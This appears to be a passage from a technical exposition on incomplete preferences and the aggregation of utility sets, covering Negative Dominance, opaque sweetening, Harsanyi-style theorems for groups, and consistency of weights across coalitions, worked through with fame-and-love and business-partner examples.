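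Lederman argues, conversely, that an agent who prefers one gamble to another, but prefers none of its prizes to any of the other's, must value some feature of the gamble as a whole. It is unclear why rationality should require that of her.

In the utility set for the fame-and-love example, (10, 0) is better than (4, 4) at every t below 1.5, and (0, 10) is better than (4, 4) at every t above 2/3. So at every t in her range at least one prize is better than (4, 4), and each valuation on its own satisfies Negative Dominance. Her preferences violate it because the coin flip is better than (4, 4) across the whole range, but neither prize is.

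Whether this is enough depends on what the gaps are. Lederman finds such an explanation natural if either one option is better or the two are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. It is less convincing if neither option is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent may choose an option only if it is best on at least one of her valuations. On that view, she is not permitted to choose (4, 4) from the three bundles, so it is no surprise that the choice between (4, 4) and the coin flip is easy. Lederman objects that she may choose (4, 4) over either of the other bundles alone, and he sees no reason why offering all three should change that.

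Giving up independence also has drawbacks. Lederman constructs a theory in which an agent values a lottery at its expected amounts only if it can rank all the lottery's outcomes against one another. He proves that the theory is consistent with Negative Dominance for an agent with a gap over every trade of one good for the other. But most people who defend violations of independence, as Allais did, consider them permissible for people who dislike risk. Here even a risk-neutral agent would have to violate independence. Lederman has no explanation of why, and he does not take a side.

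### Opaque sweetening

A better-known puzzle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010, concerns a weaker principle. A chooser neither prefers one of two prizes to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone flips a coin to decide which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to one box. The puzzle is whether the chooser must take the box with the dollar.

For the fame-and-love agent, the prizes can be four units of fame and four units of love, with one extra unit of fame in place of the dollar.

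| Coin | Sweetened box | Other box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | (5, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Tails | (1, 4) | (4, 0) |

The case for taking the sweetened box appeals to stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some. Each box is equally likely to contain the fame or the love, but the sweetened box adds a unit of fame to whichever prize it contains. Independence also implies that the agent should prefer the sweetened box, since it is the same lottery as the other box with both prizes improved.

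One can argue against a requirement to prefer the sweetened box by considering heads and tails separately. She has a gap between (5, 0) and (0, 4) if the coin landed heads, and between (1, 4) and (4, 0) if it landed tails. So she knows that she would not prefer the sweetened box if she looked inside both. Francis and Gustafsson call the principle behind this argument statewise maximality: an agent may lack a preference for one option over another if there is no state in which it would prefer the first option's outcome to the second's. Miriam Schoenfield and others have defended versions of this principle.

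Francis and Gustafsson show that an agent cannot always defer to her better-informed self. Suppose one ticket pays (5, 0) if a coin lands heads and (4, 0) if it lands tails, and another pays the reverse. She knows that she will prefer one of the tickets once she sees the coin, but before the flip she should be indifferent between them. Defenders of statewise maximality therefore need to explain why she should defer to a future lack of preference but not to a future lack of indifference.

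Their positive argument is meant to show that she should not mind which side of the coin gives which prize. It uses transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets an agent ignore states where two options have the same result. The argument involves four gambles over three equally likely states, where the possible prizes are four units of fame, four units of love, or nothing.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
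|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | fame | love | nothing |
| G₂ | nothing | love | fame |
| G₃ | love | nothing | fame |
| G₄ | love | fame | nothing |

Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping a prize with nothing. She can compare each prize with nothing, so ordinary reasoning about chances applies, and she should be indifferent to each swap. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. These gambles have the same outcome in state 3, so she must also be indifferent to swapping fame and love between states 1 and 2. In the original puzzle, this lets us swap the contents of the other box, so that it holds (4, 0) on heads and (0, 4) on tails. The sweetened box is then better whether the coin lands heads or tails.

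Someone who has given up independence may not accept the closely related Sure-Thing Principle. But statewise maximality also conflicts with a simpler judgment. Suppose one gamble pays (0, 4) on heads and (8, 4) on tails, and another pays (4, 1) on heads and (4, 8) on tails. Only fame varies in the first, so she values it at (4, 4). Only love varies in the second, so she values it at (4, 4.5) and prefers it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she has a gap between the two prizes, so statewise maximality permits her to have no preference between the gambles. Lederman, who gives an example of this kind, takes it as strong evidence against the principle, because neither gamble on its own involves any gaps.

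Doody (2019) raises a further problem in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, arguing that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle. Under this principle, an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse than another. Intransitive preferences can lead an agent through a series of trades to a sure loss. Incomplete preferences can too, but Doody thinks the argument against intransitivity is more serious.

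The example of the boxes therefore supports stochastic dominance but does not settle whether to accept Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the sweetened box, because it may contain (5, 0), which she prefers to the (4, 0) that the other box may contain. Lederman's theory without independence also includes stochastic dominance. One can consistently insist on the sweetened box and still refuse to prefer the coin flip to (4, 4).

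### The same coin flip for a group

Suppose the compromise is worth only 4 to each of the two business partners, while A is still worth 10 to the first partner and 0 to the second, and B is worth the reverse. Both partners now prefer a coin toss between A and B to the compromise, and so does the partnership if it acts only on shared preferences. But the partnership prefers neither A nor B to the compromise, because the second partner prefers the compromise to A and the first prefers it to B.

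Negative Dominance rules out the partnership's preference for the coin toss over the compromise. To comply, the partnership would have to disregard a preference both partners share, or rank A or B above the compromise against one partner's wishes. The coin toss is better than the compromise because it gives each partner a better prospect, even though neither of its results is better than the compromise. Lederman accepts that this kind of explanation has some appeal for people, but not for the several things one person values, since fame and love have no interests of their own. Negative Dominance is therefore considerably less plausible for a merger than for a single agent.

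A similar conflict arises when the members' own preferences are incomplete. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) compare two lotteries like the following, for two members who both have the fame-and-love preferences.

| Lottery | Heads: member 1 | Heads: member 2 | Tails: member 1 | Tails: member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Shared | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

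The second member has the same chances in both lotteries, and the first has better chances in the shared one. Under a weak Pareto principle for lotteries, the merger should therefore prefer the shared lottery. But moving from any outcome of the divided lottery to any outcome of the shared one makes at least one member exchange fame for love or love for fame. If the merger leaves such exchanges unranked, it prefers no outcome of the shared lottery to any outcome of the divided one, so under Negative Dominance it must not prefer the shared lottery.

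Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability, because Negative Dominance and the Pareto principle together rule it out under modest assumptions. They add that people who believe in incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance. One could instead reject the Pareto principle, arguing that nobody benefits from how their life might have gone. That is a reasonable doubt about welfare, but a merger acts on its members' preferences, and they have preferences between lotteries.

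### Aggregation without independence

The aggregation theory depends on independence to different degrees for the members and the merger. If the members violate independence, they have no utility sets for Harsanyi's weights to apply to.

If the members satisfy independence and only the merger violates it, part of the theory still holds. When the members also have complete preferences, Pareto indifference and transitivity still ensure that the merger's ranking of lotteries depends only on the members' expected utilities. But the merger no longer has to rank lotteries by a weighted sum of those utilities. For example, it could fix a scale for each partner's utility and rank lotteries by the lower of the two expected utilities. This merger has complete and transitive preferences and respects every unanimous preference. It values A and B at 0 and the coin toss between them at 5, so it violates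 independence, and no weighted sum can reproduce its ranking.

Keeping independence for the group gives much more definite results, even when preferences are incomplete. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) assume a utility set for the group, a Pareto principle for lotteries and some basic axioms, and derive a generalised form of utilitarianism for populations of variable size.

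Giving up independence for the merger alone would not reconcile it with Negative Dominance either. The partners both prefer the coin toss to the compromise because of their own expected utilities, so a merger that respects unanimous strict preferences must prefer it too. If the merger also leaves A and B unranked against the compromise, it violates Negative Dominance whether or not it satisfies independence.

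## The aggregation theorem for incomplete preferences

From here on, the members and the merger all satisfy independence, along with the other axioms behind utility sets. Each member i has a utility set Uᵢ, and the merger has a utility set U₀. Danan and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition explained below, the merger satisfies Pareto preference if and only if every function u₀ in U₀ has the form

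u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ + c,

where u₁ comes from U₁, u₂ from U₂ and so on, no weight is negative, and c is a constant.

In Harsanyi's theorem, the merger and the members each have one utility function. In the theorem for incomplete preferences, each may have a set of utility functions, and each function in the merger's set can combine different functions from the members' sets with different weights. When every set contains a single function, the two theorems coincide.

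Half of the result is easy to check. If every member weakly prefers p to q, then every function in every member's set gives p at least as much expected utility as q. Any non-negative weighted sum of those functions does too, so the merger weakly prefers p to q.

The theorem limits what U₀ may contain but does not require it to contain any particular utility function. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) note in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that the merger may therefore discard a utility function even if every member has it. The weights may also all be zero, since a merger that is indifferent between all lotteries trivially satisfies Pareto preference. Kurata and Nakamura exclude that case by assuming the merger is not indifferent to everything.

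### A merger for two undecided members

Suppose Fay and Lou will share whatever fame and love the merger obtains. Fay leans towards fame and values x units of fame and y units of love at x + t·y for every t from 1/2 to 1. Lou leans towards love and values them at x + t·y for every t from 1 to 2.

| Trade | Fay | Lou | Pareto preference requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fame for 3 love | favours | favours | the merger to favour it |
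| 1 love for 3 fame | favours | favours | the merger to favour it |
| 1 fame for 1.5 love | gap | favours | nothing |
| 1 love for 1.5 fame | favours | gap | nothing |
| 1 fame for 1 love | opposes | favours | nothing |

A weighted sum of one valuation from each of them is

w₁(x + s·y) + w₂(x + t·y) = (w₁ + w₂)(x + r·y), where r = (w₁s + w₂t)/(w₁ + w₂).

The merger's rate r is an average of s and t, so it lies between 1/2 and 2. Every rate in that range is possible, because the merger can take any rate up to 1 from Fay alone and any rate from 1 upwards from Lou alone. A merger that isn't indifferent to everything therefore satisfies Pareto preference exactly when all its rates lie between 1/2 and 2.

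This leaves many options. The merger could value every bundle at x + y and have no gaps, or it could use every t from 3/4 to 3/2. If it uses the full range from 1/2 to 2, it has the same preferences as the fame-and-love agent in earlier sections. It then has more gaps than either Fay or Lou, because it also doesn't rank the trades they disagree on.

We can infer very little about the weights from the merger's preferences. A merger that values every bundle at x + y may have taken that function from Fay and ignored Lou, or the reverse. It may also have given equal weight to Fay's x + y/2 and Lou's x + 3y/2, or twice as much weight to Fay's x + y/2 as to Lou's x + 2y. Danan and colleagues point out that the weights are even less unique than in Harsanyi's theorem, because the functions chosen from the members' sets are not unique either.

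### Why the weighted sums appear

For Fay and Lou, the theorem follows directly from Harsanyi's. Every valuation of Fay's is a weighted average of x + y/2 and x + y, so we can replace her with two artificial agents who have complete preferences and whose valuations are these two functions. Fay weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when both of her agents do. We can replace Lou in the same way, with agents whose valuations are x + y and x + 2y.

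An agent who maximises any one function in the merger's set respects every unanimous preference of the four artificial agents, so by Harsanyi's theorem that function is a non-negative weighted sum of their functions plus a constant. Fay's two agents, with weights a and b, contribute a(x + y/2) + b(x + y). This is (a + b) times a weighted average of their two functions, and that average is one of Fay's valuations. Danan and colleagues mention this argument for members whose sets have finitely many extreme functions.

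Some utility sets have infinitely many, so the general proof uses the cones of favoured directions from the utility-set theorem. Cᵢ denotes member i's cone, and Cᵢ* denotes its dual, the set of utility functions that respect all of member i's weak preferences. The proof has four steps.

1. All the members favour a direction exactly when it lies in the intersection of C₁, …, Cₘ. Pareto preference therefore means that this intersection lies inside the merger's cone, C₀.
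2. Taking duals reverses the inclusion. A function in C₀* has a non-negative dot product with everything in C₀, and therefore with everything in the intersection. So C₀* lies inside the dual of the intersection.
3. The dual of the intersection is the sum C₁* + … + Cₘ*, plus any boundary points that the sum lacks. The sum contains every function that results from adding one function from each dual. Such a function never opposes a direction that all the members favour. Conversely, if a function u lies outside the sum and its boundary, a flat boundary separates u from them. The direction perpendicular to that boundary has a negative dot product with u and a non-negative one with every function in every Cᵢ*. All the members favour this direction and u opposes it, so u is not in the dual of the intersection.
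4. Apart from boundary points again, Cᵢ* consists of non-negative multiples of the functions in Uᵢ, plus constants. Each function in U₀ is therefore a sum of one such multiple from each member and a constant.

Fay's favoured directions run from (1, −1), which is one more unit of fame and one fewer of love, to (−1, 2). Lou's run from (2, −1) to (−1, 1). Both favour the directions from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). On the dual side, Fay's valuations run from (1, 1/2) to (1, 1) and Lou's from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and adding them gives every valuation from (1, 1/2) to (1, 2). More valuations are open to the merger when the members agree on fewer directions.

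### Respecting only shared indifference

If the merger satisfies only Pareto indifference, complete members may have negative weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Incomplete members can each enter the sum twice:

u₀ = (a₁u₁ − b₁v₁) + … + (aₘuₘ − bₘvₘ) + c.

Here uᵢ and vᵢ both come from Uᵢ, and no aᵢ or bᵢ is negative. Danan and colleagues call this bi-utilitarianism. If a member has only one function, uᵢ and vᵢ are the same, and the two terms combine into one with weight aᵢ − bᵢ, which may have either sign.

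The proof reuses the previous one, with each member replaced by an artificial agent that weakly prefers p to q exactly when the member is indifferent between them. Pareto indifference for the members then amounts to Pareto preference for the artificial agents. An artificial agent favours a direction only if the member favours both that direction and its opposite. The cone of directions it favours is therefore smaller than the member's, and the dual of this smaller cone contains all differences between functions in Cᵢ*. The second, negative entry comes from these differences.

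Pareto indifference requires very little of a merger for Fay and Lou. Fay is indifferent between two lotteries only if they have equal expected value under both x + y/2 and x + y, which means that they have the same expected fame and the same expected love. The same is true of Lou. So the merger need only be indifferent between lotteries with the same expected amount of each good. It could value bundles at x + 3y, which is 2(x + 2y) − (x + y) and puts more value on love than Lou ever does, or it could even try to minimise both goods.

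The two entries cannot always be replaced with a single function from the member's set and a single weight of either sign. Danan and colleagues show this with an example that has four outcomes and two members. Member 1 has the complete preferences given by u₁, and member 2's set contains a, b and all their averages.

| Outcome | u₁ | a | b | Merger u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
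| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two different lotteries leave both members indifferent, so Pareto indifference holds trivially. As the theorem predicts, u₀ is a bi-utilitarian sum, namely u₁ + 2a − b. But u₀ can't be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of u₁ and a single function from member 2's set. The constant would have to be 0, because H is worth 0 on every function. Member 1's weight would have to be 1, because F is worth 1 to the merger and to member 1 but always 0 to member 2. Member 2's weight would also have to be 1, because of G. The function from member 2's set would then have to value E at 3, as 2a − b does, to bring the total to 4, but all the functions member 2 finds reasonable value E between −1 and 1.

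This merger also violates Pareto preference. Member 1 values a coin toss between F and G at 1/2, and a coin toss between E and H at 1/2 as well. Member 2 values the first toss at exactly 1/2 and the second at anything from −1/2 to 1/2, and so prefers the first. The merger values the first at 1 and the second at 2, so it prefers the second.

### When a weighted sum is only a limit

The theorem needs a closedness condition because of the boundary points in the proof. The condition applies to the set of all functions formed by adding non-negative multiples of the members' functions and a constant, and it requires this set to include its boundary. If the set does not, each function in the merger's set is still a limit of weighted sums, but it may not be a weighted sum itself.

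Danan and colleagues' counterexample uses a round utility set, which, like those mentioned earlier, no finite set can replace. Member 2 has one utility function for every pair of numbers r and s with r² + s² ≤ 1.

| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | r | −1 |
| G | 0 | s | 1 |
| H | 0 | −1 − r − s | −1 |

When r = −1 and s = 0, member 2's function is exactly the opposite of member 1's, so the two can agree only on changes that raise or lower the probabilities of E and F equally. Member 2's neighbouring functions rule out more changes. The only ones that both members weakly favour take probability equally from G and H and add it equally to E and F. The merger assigns value 0 both to a coin toss between E and F and to one between G and H, so it is indifferent to these changes and satisfies Pareto preference.

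But the merger's function is not a weighted sum. Each function's four values add up to zero, so any constant must be zero too. The merger's values for E and F also add up to zero, while in a weighted sum they add up to w₂(1 + r). Either w₂ = 0 or r = −1, and if r = −1 then s = 0. In both cases the sum values G at 0, while the merger values it at 1. Weighted sums can only come close:

| w₁ | w₂ | r | s | Values of E, F, G, H |
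|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | −0.995 | 0.1 | 1, −0.95, 1, −1.05 |
| 99 | 100 | −0.99995 | 0.01 | 1, −0.995, 1, −1.005 |

As the approximation improves, the weights grow without limit, and the merger's function is the small remainder after two very large, nearly opposite terms cancel.

Danan and colleagues identify two cases in which one can always choose utility sets that satisfy the closedness condition. In the first, finitely many functions can represent each member's preferences. In the second, the members minimally agree, meaning that there is a pair of lotteries p and q such that every member prefers p to q, and none of these preferences lies at the edge of a gap. For members with complete preferences, this only requires that they all have the same strict preference over some pair. Fay and Lou fit both cases, since two functions represent each one's preferences and both want more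 fame and more love. The closedness condition should therefore rarely matter to a merger in practice, and even where it fails, a weighted sum can approximate the merger's function as closely as one likes. Pareto indifference needs no such condition, because the differences between functions form a flat subspace, which always includes its boundary.

### Weights that depend on the valuation

The choice of which of each member's utility functions to respect is not always separate from the choice of how much weight each member gets. If the two choices were separate, the merger's set of utility functions would contain every combination of an admissible weighting with an admissible selection of the members' functions. This holds when the members' preferences are complete, because only the weights can vary, and when the merger's preferences are complete, because there is only one weighting and one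 selection.

Danan and colleagues return to the members with functions u₁, a and b. Suppose the merger's set contains ¾u₁ + ¼a, ¼u₁ + ¾b and all weighted averages of the two. Both are sums of the members' functions with non-negative weights, so the merger satisfies Pareto preference. Let p be a lottery with a 40% chance of E and a 60% chance of G, and let q be a lottery with a 60% chance of F and a 40% chance of H.

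| Combination | Value of p | Value of q | In the merger's set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¾u₁ + ¼a | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| ¼u₁ + ¾b | 0.25 | 0.15 | yes |
| ¾u₁ + ¼b | 0.35 | 0.45 | no |
| ¼u₁ + ¾a | 0.85 | 0.15 | no |

Member 1 prefers q, member 2 prefers p, and the merger prefers p. If its weights and its selection of functions were separate, its set would have to include the third combination, which favours q, and the merger would have a gap between p and q instead. This merger gives member 2 a weight of ¼ when it uses a, the function on which E is good, and ¾ when it uses b, on which E is bad. Pareto preference allows the weight to vary in this way, although it is hard to say what weight such a merger assigns to member 2.

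### One rule for every group

Someone who designs a merger before knowing what its members will want needs a rule that works for any utility sets they might have. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013) studied such rules in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*. They assume a Pareto condition and a version of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which how the merger's functions value two lotteries depends only on how the members' functions value those two lotteries.

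With at least three outcomes, a rule satisfies this condition and Pareto preference exactly when it uses one fixed set of weightings for all groups and combines each weighting with every selection of functions. The weights then don't depend on which functions are selected, but the merger can no longer leave out any function of a member with nonzero weight. If the merger must also have a single utility function whenever all its members do, the fixed set contains just one weighting.

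If the rule gives Fay and Lou equal weight, adding their valuations gives 2x + (s + t)y, where s + t runs from 3/2 to 3. Dividing by 2, the merger's range is from 3/4 to 3/2. Other weights change the range but never reduce it to a single value, because the top is always twice the bottom, as it is for Fay and for Lou. The 2015 theorem allows a merger that values every bundle at x + y for these two members, but no rule of this kind produces one.

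A rule cannot pick one function from each set, as the case of a single member shows. Under the two conditions, the merger's range of values for a lottery depends only on the member's range for it. Suppose the member has one function on which p is worth 1 and q is worth 0, another with these values reversed, and all their averages. Both lotteries range from 0 to 1, so the rule must give them the same value. A coin toss between them is worth exactly 1/2 on every function, so that value must be 1/2. By the same reasoning, any lottery that ranges from 0 to 1/2 gets 1/4. Now add a third function on which both lotteries are worth 0. Each of them still ranges from 0 to 1 and gets 1/2, so the coin toss between them must also get 1/2. But the coin toss now ranges from 0 to 1/2, so it should get 1/4.

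If the rule satisfies only Pareto indifference, each member again enters twice, and the second entry can itself create indecision. Danan and colleagues compare the rule U₁ + U₂ with 2(U₁ + U₂) − (U₁ + U₂), where the subtracted functions may differ from the added ones. The rules agree if each member has a single function. If each member's functions give a lottery values from 0 to 1, the first rule gives it values from 0 to 2 and the second gives it values from −2 to 4.

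These rules depend on the scale of each function as well as on preferences. The functions above give a unit of fame the value 1. If we rescale them so that a unit of love has the value 1, Fay's and Lou's preferences stay the same, but the merger with equal weights gets a range from 2/3 to 4/3 instead of 3/4 to 3/2. The independence condition is also demanding, since it requires consistency across groups that may never exist. A merger for one known group can do without it. In their 2015 article, Danan and colleagues left open whether some weaker condition would let a merger select among its members' functions while keeping weights and functions separate.

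### Stronger conditions and no continuity

Danan and colleagues consider only Pareto indifference and Pareto preference. McCarthy and colleagues add two further conditions:

- Strict Pareto: if every member weakly prefers p to q and at least one strictly prefers it, the merger strictly prefers p.
- A condition on gaps: if one member has a gap between p and q and all the others weakly prefer p, the merger does not weakly prefer q.

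Strict Pareto makes little difference for Fay and Lou. It rules out a merger that uses only x + y/2, because both would gladly give up one unit of fame for two of love, while this merger would be indifferent to the trade. It also rules out a merger that uses only x + 2y and one that is indifferent to everything.

The condition on gaps has more effect. A merger that uses only x + 3y/2 gives up one unit of fame for 0.8 units of love, although Fay opposes this trade and Lou has no preference about it. The condition forbids overriding one member's preference like this when nobody has the opposite preference. For Fay and Lou, it requires the merger's range to include t = 1, the only rate both consider reasonable. When all members but one are indifferent to a change, the condition applies in both directions, so the merger must share the remaining member's gap.

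McCarthy and colleagues also drop continuity. In their version of the fame-and-love example, money is a third good that matters only as a tie-breaker. No utility set can represent this preference, for the same reason that none could represent the preferences of someone who uses love only to break ties over fame. McCarthy and colleagues instead give each lottery a list of numbers, which here would be the expected values of x + y/2, x + 2y and money. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if its first two numbers are at least as high and, when both are equal, its third is also at least as high.

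Lists of this kind can be added together and multiplied by numbers, which is all the aggregation theorem requires. If the members and the merger satisfy independence, Pareto indifference holds exactly when some linear transformation of the members' lists represents the merger's preferences. Pareto preference also holds exactly when the transformation can be chosen so that it always turns an improvement for the members into an improvement for the merger. If all four conditions hold and there are finitely many members, one can choose the lists so that the merger's list is the sum of its members' lists. McCarthy and colleagues suggest arranging the numbers in tables, with rows that must all agree and columns in order of priority. Harsanyi's theorem is the case in which each table holds a single number.

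This result covers many more preferences than the theorem of Danan and colleagues, but it is less informative about the merger where utility sets exist. Its rule for ranking the combined lists depends partly on the merger's own preferences, so the sum does not show which of a member's valuations the merger has adopted.

### Infinitely many members

Groups with infinitely many members arise if the merger acts for all future generations. McCarthy and colleagues note that even a small group can give rise to an infinite one, because a decision-maker who is unsure what each member wants may model that member as an infinite set of possible types.

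When there are finitely many outcomes, allowing infinitely many members changes little. Danan and colleagues combine all the members into one artificial agent, whose set contains every member's utility functions and their averages, and apply their theorem to that agent, again assuming closedness. Each function in the merger's set is still a sum over finitely many members, because with n outcomes utility functions are vectors in n-dimensional space, where any weighted sum of vectors can be written using at most n of them.

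With infinitely many outcomes, the merger may have to take account of all the members at once, and their utilities may have no sum. McCarthy and colleagues replace addition with a linear rule that agrees with ordinary addition when only finitely many members are involved. One can still split the members into two groups and add the values the merger assigns to each.

In one example, an outcome gives each of infinitely many people a utility between 0 and 1, and the merger averages these utilities with equal, infinitely small weights. Making one person better off always makes an outcome rank higher for the merger, so strict Pareto holds, and so do the other three conditions. But a benefit to any finite number of people counts for less than the slightest benefit to everyone. Each person's preferences are complete and continuous, while the merger violates both the Archimedean axiom and Herstein–Milnor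 continuity. The merger can therefore fail to be continuous even when every member's preferences are continuous.

An ordinary sum works if each lottery gives only finitely many people any chance of existing, even if there is no limit to how many people could exist across all lotteries. McCarthy and colleagues assume that the preferences attributed to a person are indifferent between lotteries in which that person is certain not to exist, and they set the utility of those lotteries to zero. For each lottery, all but finitely many terms are then zero, and the merger's value is the sum of the rest.

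## Gaps that arise only in the merging

A merger may be unable to rank two options even if each of its members can. When each member has a single utility function, every function in the merger's set is a weighted sum of the same u₁, …, uₘ, so the merger's functions can differ only in their weights. Danan and colleagues describe such a merger by a convex set of weightings. The merger has complete preferences if this set contains only one weighting. If it contains every non-negative weighting, the merger weakly prefers one lottery to another only when all the members do.

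### Unsettled weights

The two business partners have complete preferences. A is worth 10 to the first partner and 0 to the second, B is worth the reverse, and the compromise C is worth 6 to each. Suppose they want the merged agent to maximise u₁ + k·u₂ but agree only on a range for k, the weight on the second partner's utility relative to the first's. The merged agent prefers one option to another when that option is worth more for every k in the range. For a given k, A is worth 10, B is worth 10k and C is worth 6 + 6k. The last column compares C with a lottery that gives a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B, which is worth 7.5 + 2.5k.

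| Admissible k | A or B | C or A | C or B | C or the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | indifferent | C | C | C |
| 4/5 to 5/4 | gap | C | C | C |
| 1/2 to 2 | gap | gap | gap | C |
| any | gap | gap | gap | gap |

The partners can sometimes reach a decision by agreeing only roughly on k. If they agree that k is between 4/5 and 5/4, the merged agent chooses C from the three outcomes, and they don't have to settle how A compares with B.

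When k ranges from 1/2 to 2, the merger's preferences have the same form as the fame-and-love agent's, with the partners' utilities in place of the two goods. The same pattern of preferences can therefore come from one undecided person or from two decided people who cannot agree on a rate.

The Pareto conditions do not determine how wide the range should be. Any set of non-negative weightings satisfies Pareto preference, and the condition on gaps from McCarthy and colleagues applies only when some member has a gap, and neither partner has one. The range has to come from comparisons between the members' utilities. People who doubt that such comparisons can be exact may still accept rough limits, for instance that one person's mild headache matters less than another's broken leg. Economists sometimes use money instead, and count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the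 losers. This avoids comparing utilities directly, but what people will pay also depends on how much money they have.

### How few comparisons are enough

Two members can settle their rate by agreeing on the value of a single outcome. *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) gives an example with prizes of $0, $200, $500 and $1,000. Both members value $0 at 0 and $1,000 at 1. The first values $200 at 0.20 and $500 at 0.50, while the second values them at 0.40 and 0.75.

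Suppose they agree to value $500 at 0.55 as a pair. This fixes the first person's weight at 0.8 and the second's at 0.2, so their joint value for $200 must be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24. If they picked 0.32 instead, they would violate the Pareto condition. As a pair, they would value a 60% chance of $500 at 0.33, and a lottery with a 75% chance of $200 and a 12% chance of $1,000 at 0.36. Yet each person prefers the chance of $500, the first by 0.30 to 0.27 and the second by 0.45 to 0.42.

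Members can also fix their relative weights by agreeing on a single trade-off. In another example from Baucells and Sarin, a marketing department would pay $10 million to launch a product six months earlier, and a research department would pay $5 million. If they compromise on $8 million, they settle their relative weights and therefore every other trade-off on which they differ. Baucells and Sarin advise the members to check these consequences and renegotiate if they dislike them.

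For larger groups, we need a condition that connects the preferences of different subgroups. In the 2008 version of *Multiperson Utility*, Shapley and Baucells give every coalition of members its own preference, which may be incomplete, and assume the extended Pareto rule. Under this rule, if two coalitions with no member in common both weakly prefer p to q, then so does their union, and its preference is strict if either of theirs is. When each coalition has only one member, this is the ordinary Pareto condition in its strict form.

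Suppose members 1 and 2 agree that one unit of member 2's utility is worth two of member 1's, and members 2 and 3 agree that one unit of member 3's is worth three of member 2's. By the rule, every utility function of the trio must be a weighted sum of u₁ + 2u₂ and u₃. It must also be a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ + 3u₃. If the three members' utilities are linearly independent, only u₁ + 2u₂ + 6u₃ and its multiples satisfy both conditions. The trio therefore has complete preferences, although we did not assume this, and it treats one unit of member 3's utility as worth six of member 1's.

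The rates multiply like exchange rates between currencies, which is why Shapley and Baucells call the condition "no arbitrage." Suppose members 1 and 3 had separately agreed on a rate of four instead of six, and consider three changes in the members' expected utilities.

| Change | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 trade at their rate of two | +6 | −3 | 0 |
| Members 2 and 3 trade at their rate of three | 0 | +3 | −1 |
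| Members 1 and 3 trade at their rate of four | −4 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The two members involved in each trade are, as a pair, indifferent to it, and the other member is unaffected, so the trio must be indifferent to it too. But the three trades together benefit member 1 at nobody's expense, so the trio must strictly prefer the total change, which contradicts its indifference to each trade.

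A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but n − 1 rates are enough to determine the members' weights. Baucells and Sarin state the theorem for groups in which every pair has complete preferences and any three members' utilities are linearly independent. The extended Pareto rule then holds exactly when every coalition has complete preferences and maximises a weighted average of its members' utilities, with the same relative weights in every coalition. The weights follow from the rates for n − 1 pairs that form a spanning tree, meaning that they link all the members without closing a loop. Ten members form 45 pairs but need only nine such rates. A member's weight is the product of the rates along the path from that member to a chosen reference member.

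Even less is necessary if only the whole group's preference matters. *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) restates the result so that only the pairs in the tree must have complete preferences. In the trio, members 1 and 3 do not need to compare their utilities.

They also show that larger coalitions can take the place of pairs if the members satisfy Independent Prospects, which means that each member has some choice that matters only to them. For example, if the coalition of members 1, 2 and 3 and the coalition of 3, 4 and 5 both have complete preferences, then so does the whole group of five. Independent Prospects requires more outcomes than members, and the result can fail without it. In their counterexample with four members, the coalition of 1 and 2 and the coalition of 2, 3 and 4 both have complete preferences, but the whole group does not.

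All these results start from some coalitions that already have complete preferences. Baucells and Sarin assume that any two members can reach an agreement. If pairs agree only on a range for the rate between their utilities, the ranges multiply along a chain of pairs, as exact rates do. If ten members form a chain and each pair of neighbours agrees only that their rate lies between 1/2 and 2, the rate between the two ends could be anything from 1/512 to 512. If one member instead compares utilities with each of the other nine, with the same ranges, the rate between any two members lies between 1/4 and 4. Further comparisons, which would be redundant if the rates were exact, can narrow these ranges.

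People who negotiate in separate pairs may also agree on rates that are inconsistent when multiplied together, in which case the group's weights would depend on which pairs it asked. Baucells and Sarin leave it as an empirical question whether the choice of tree has a systematic effect. If it does, and the group has no reason to favour one tree, the group could treat all the resulting weightings as admissible, and its preferences would again have gaps.

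### Members with different beliefs

So far the members have agreed on all probabilities. Now suppose the first partner thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and the second thinks it is 20%. They can take the compromise C or a bet that yields A if it rains and B if it does not. Each partner expects 8 from the bet and 6 from C, so both prefer the bet. But a merged agent that gives them equal weight values both A and B at 10, so it values the bet at 10 whatever probability it assigns to rain. It values C at 12, so it prefers C even though both partners prefer the bet.

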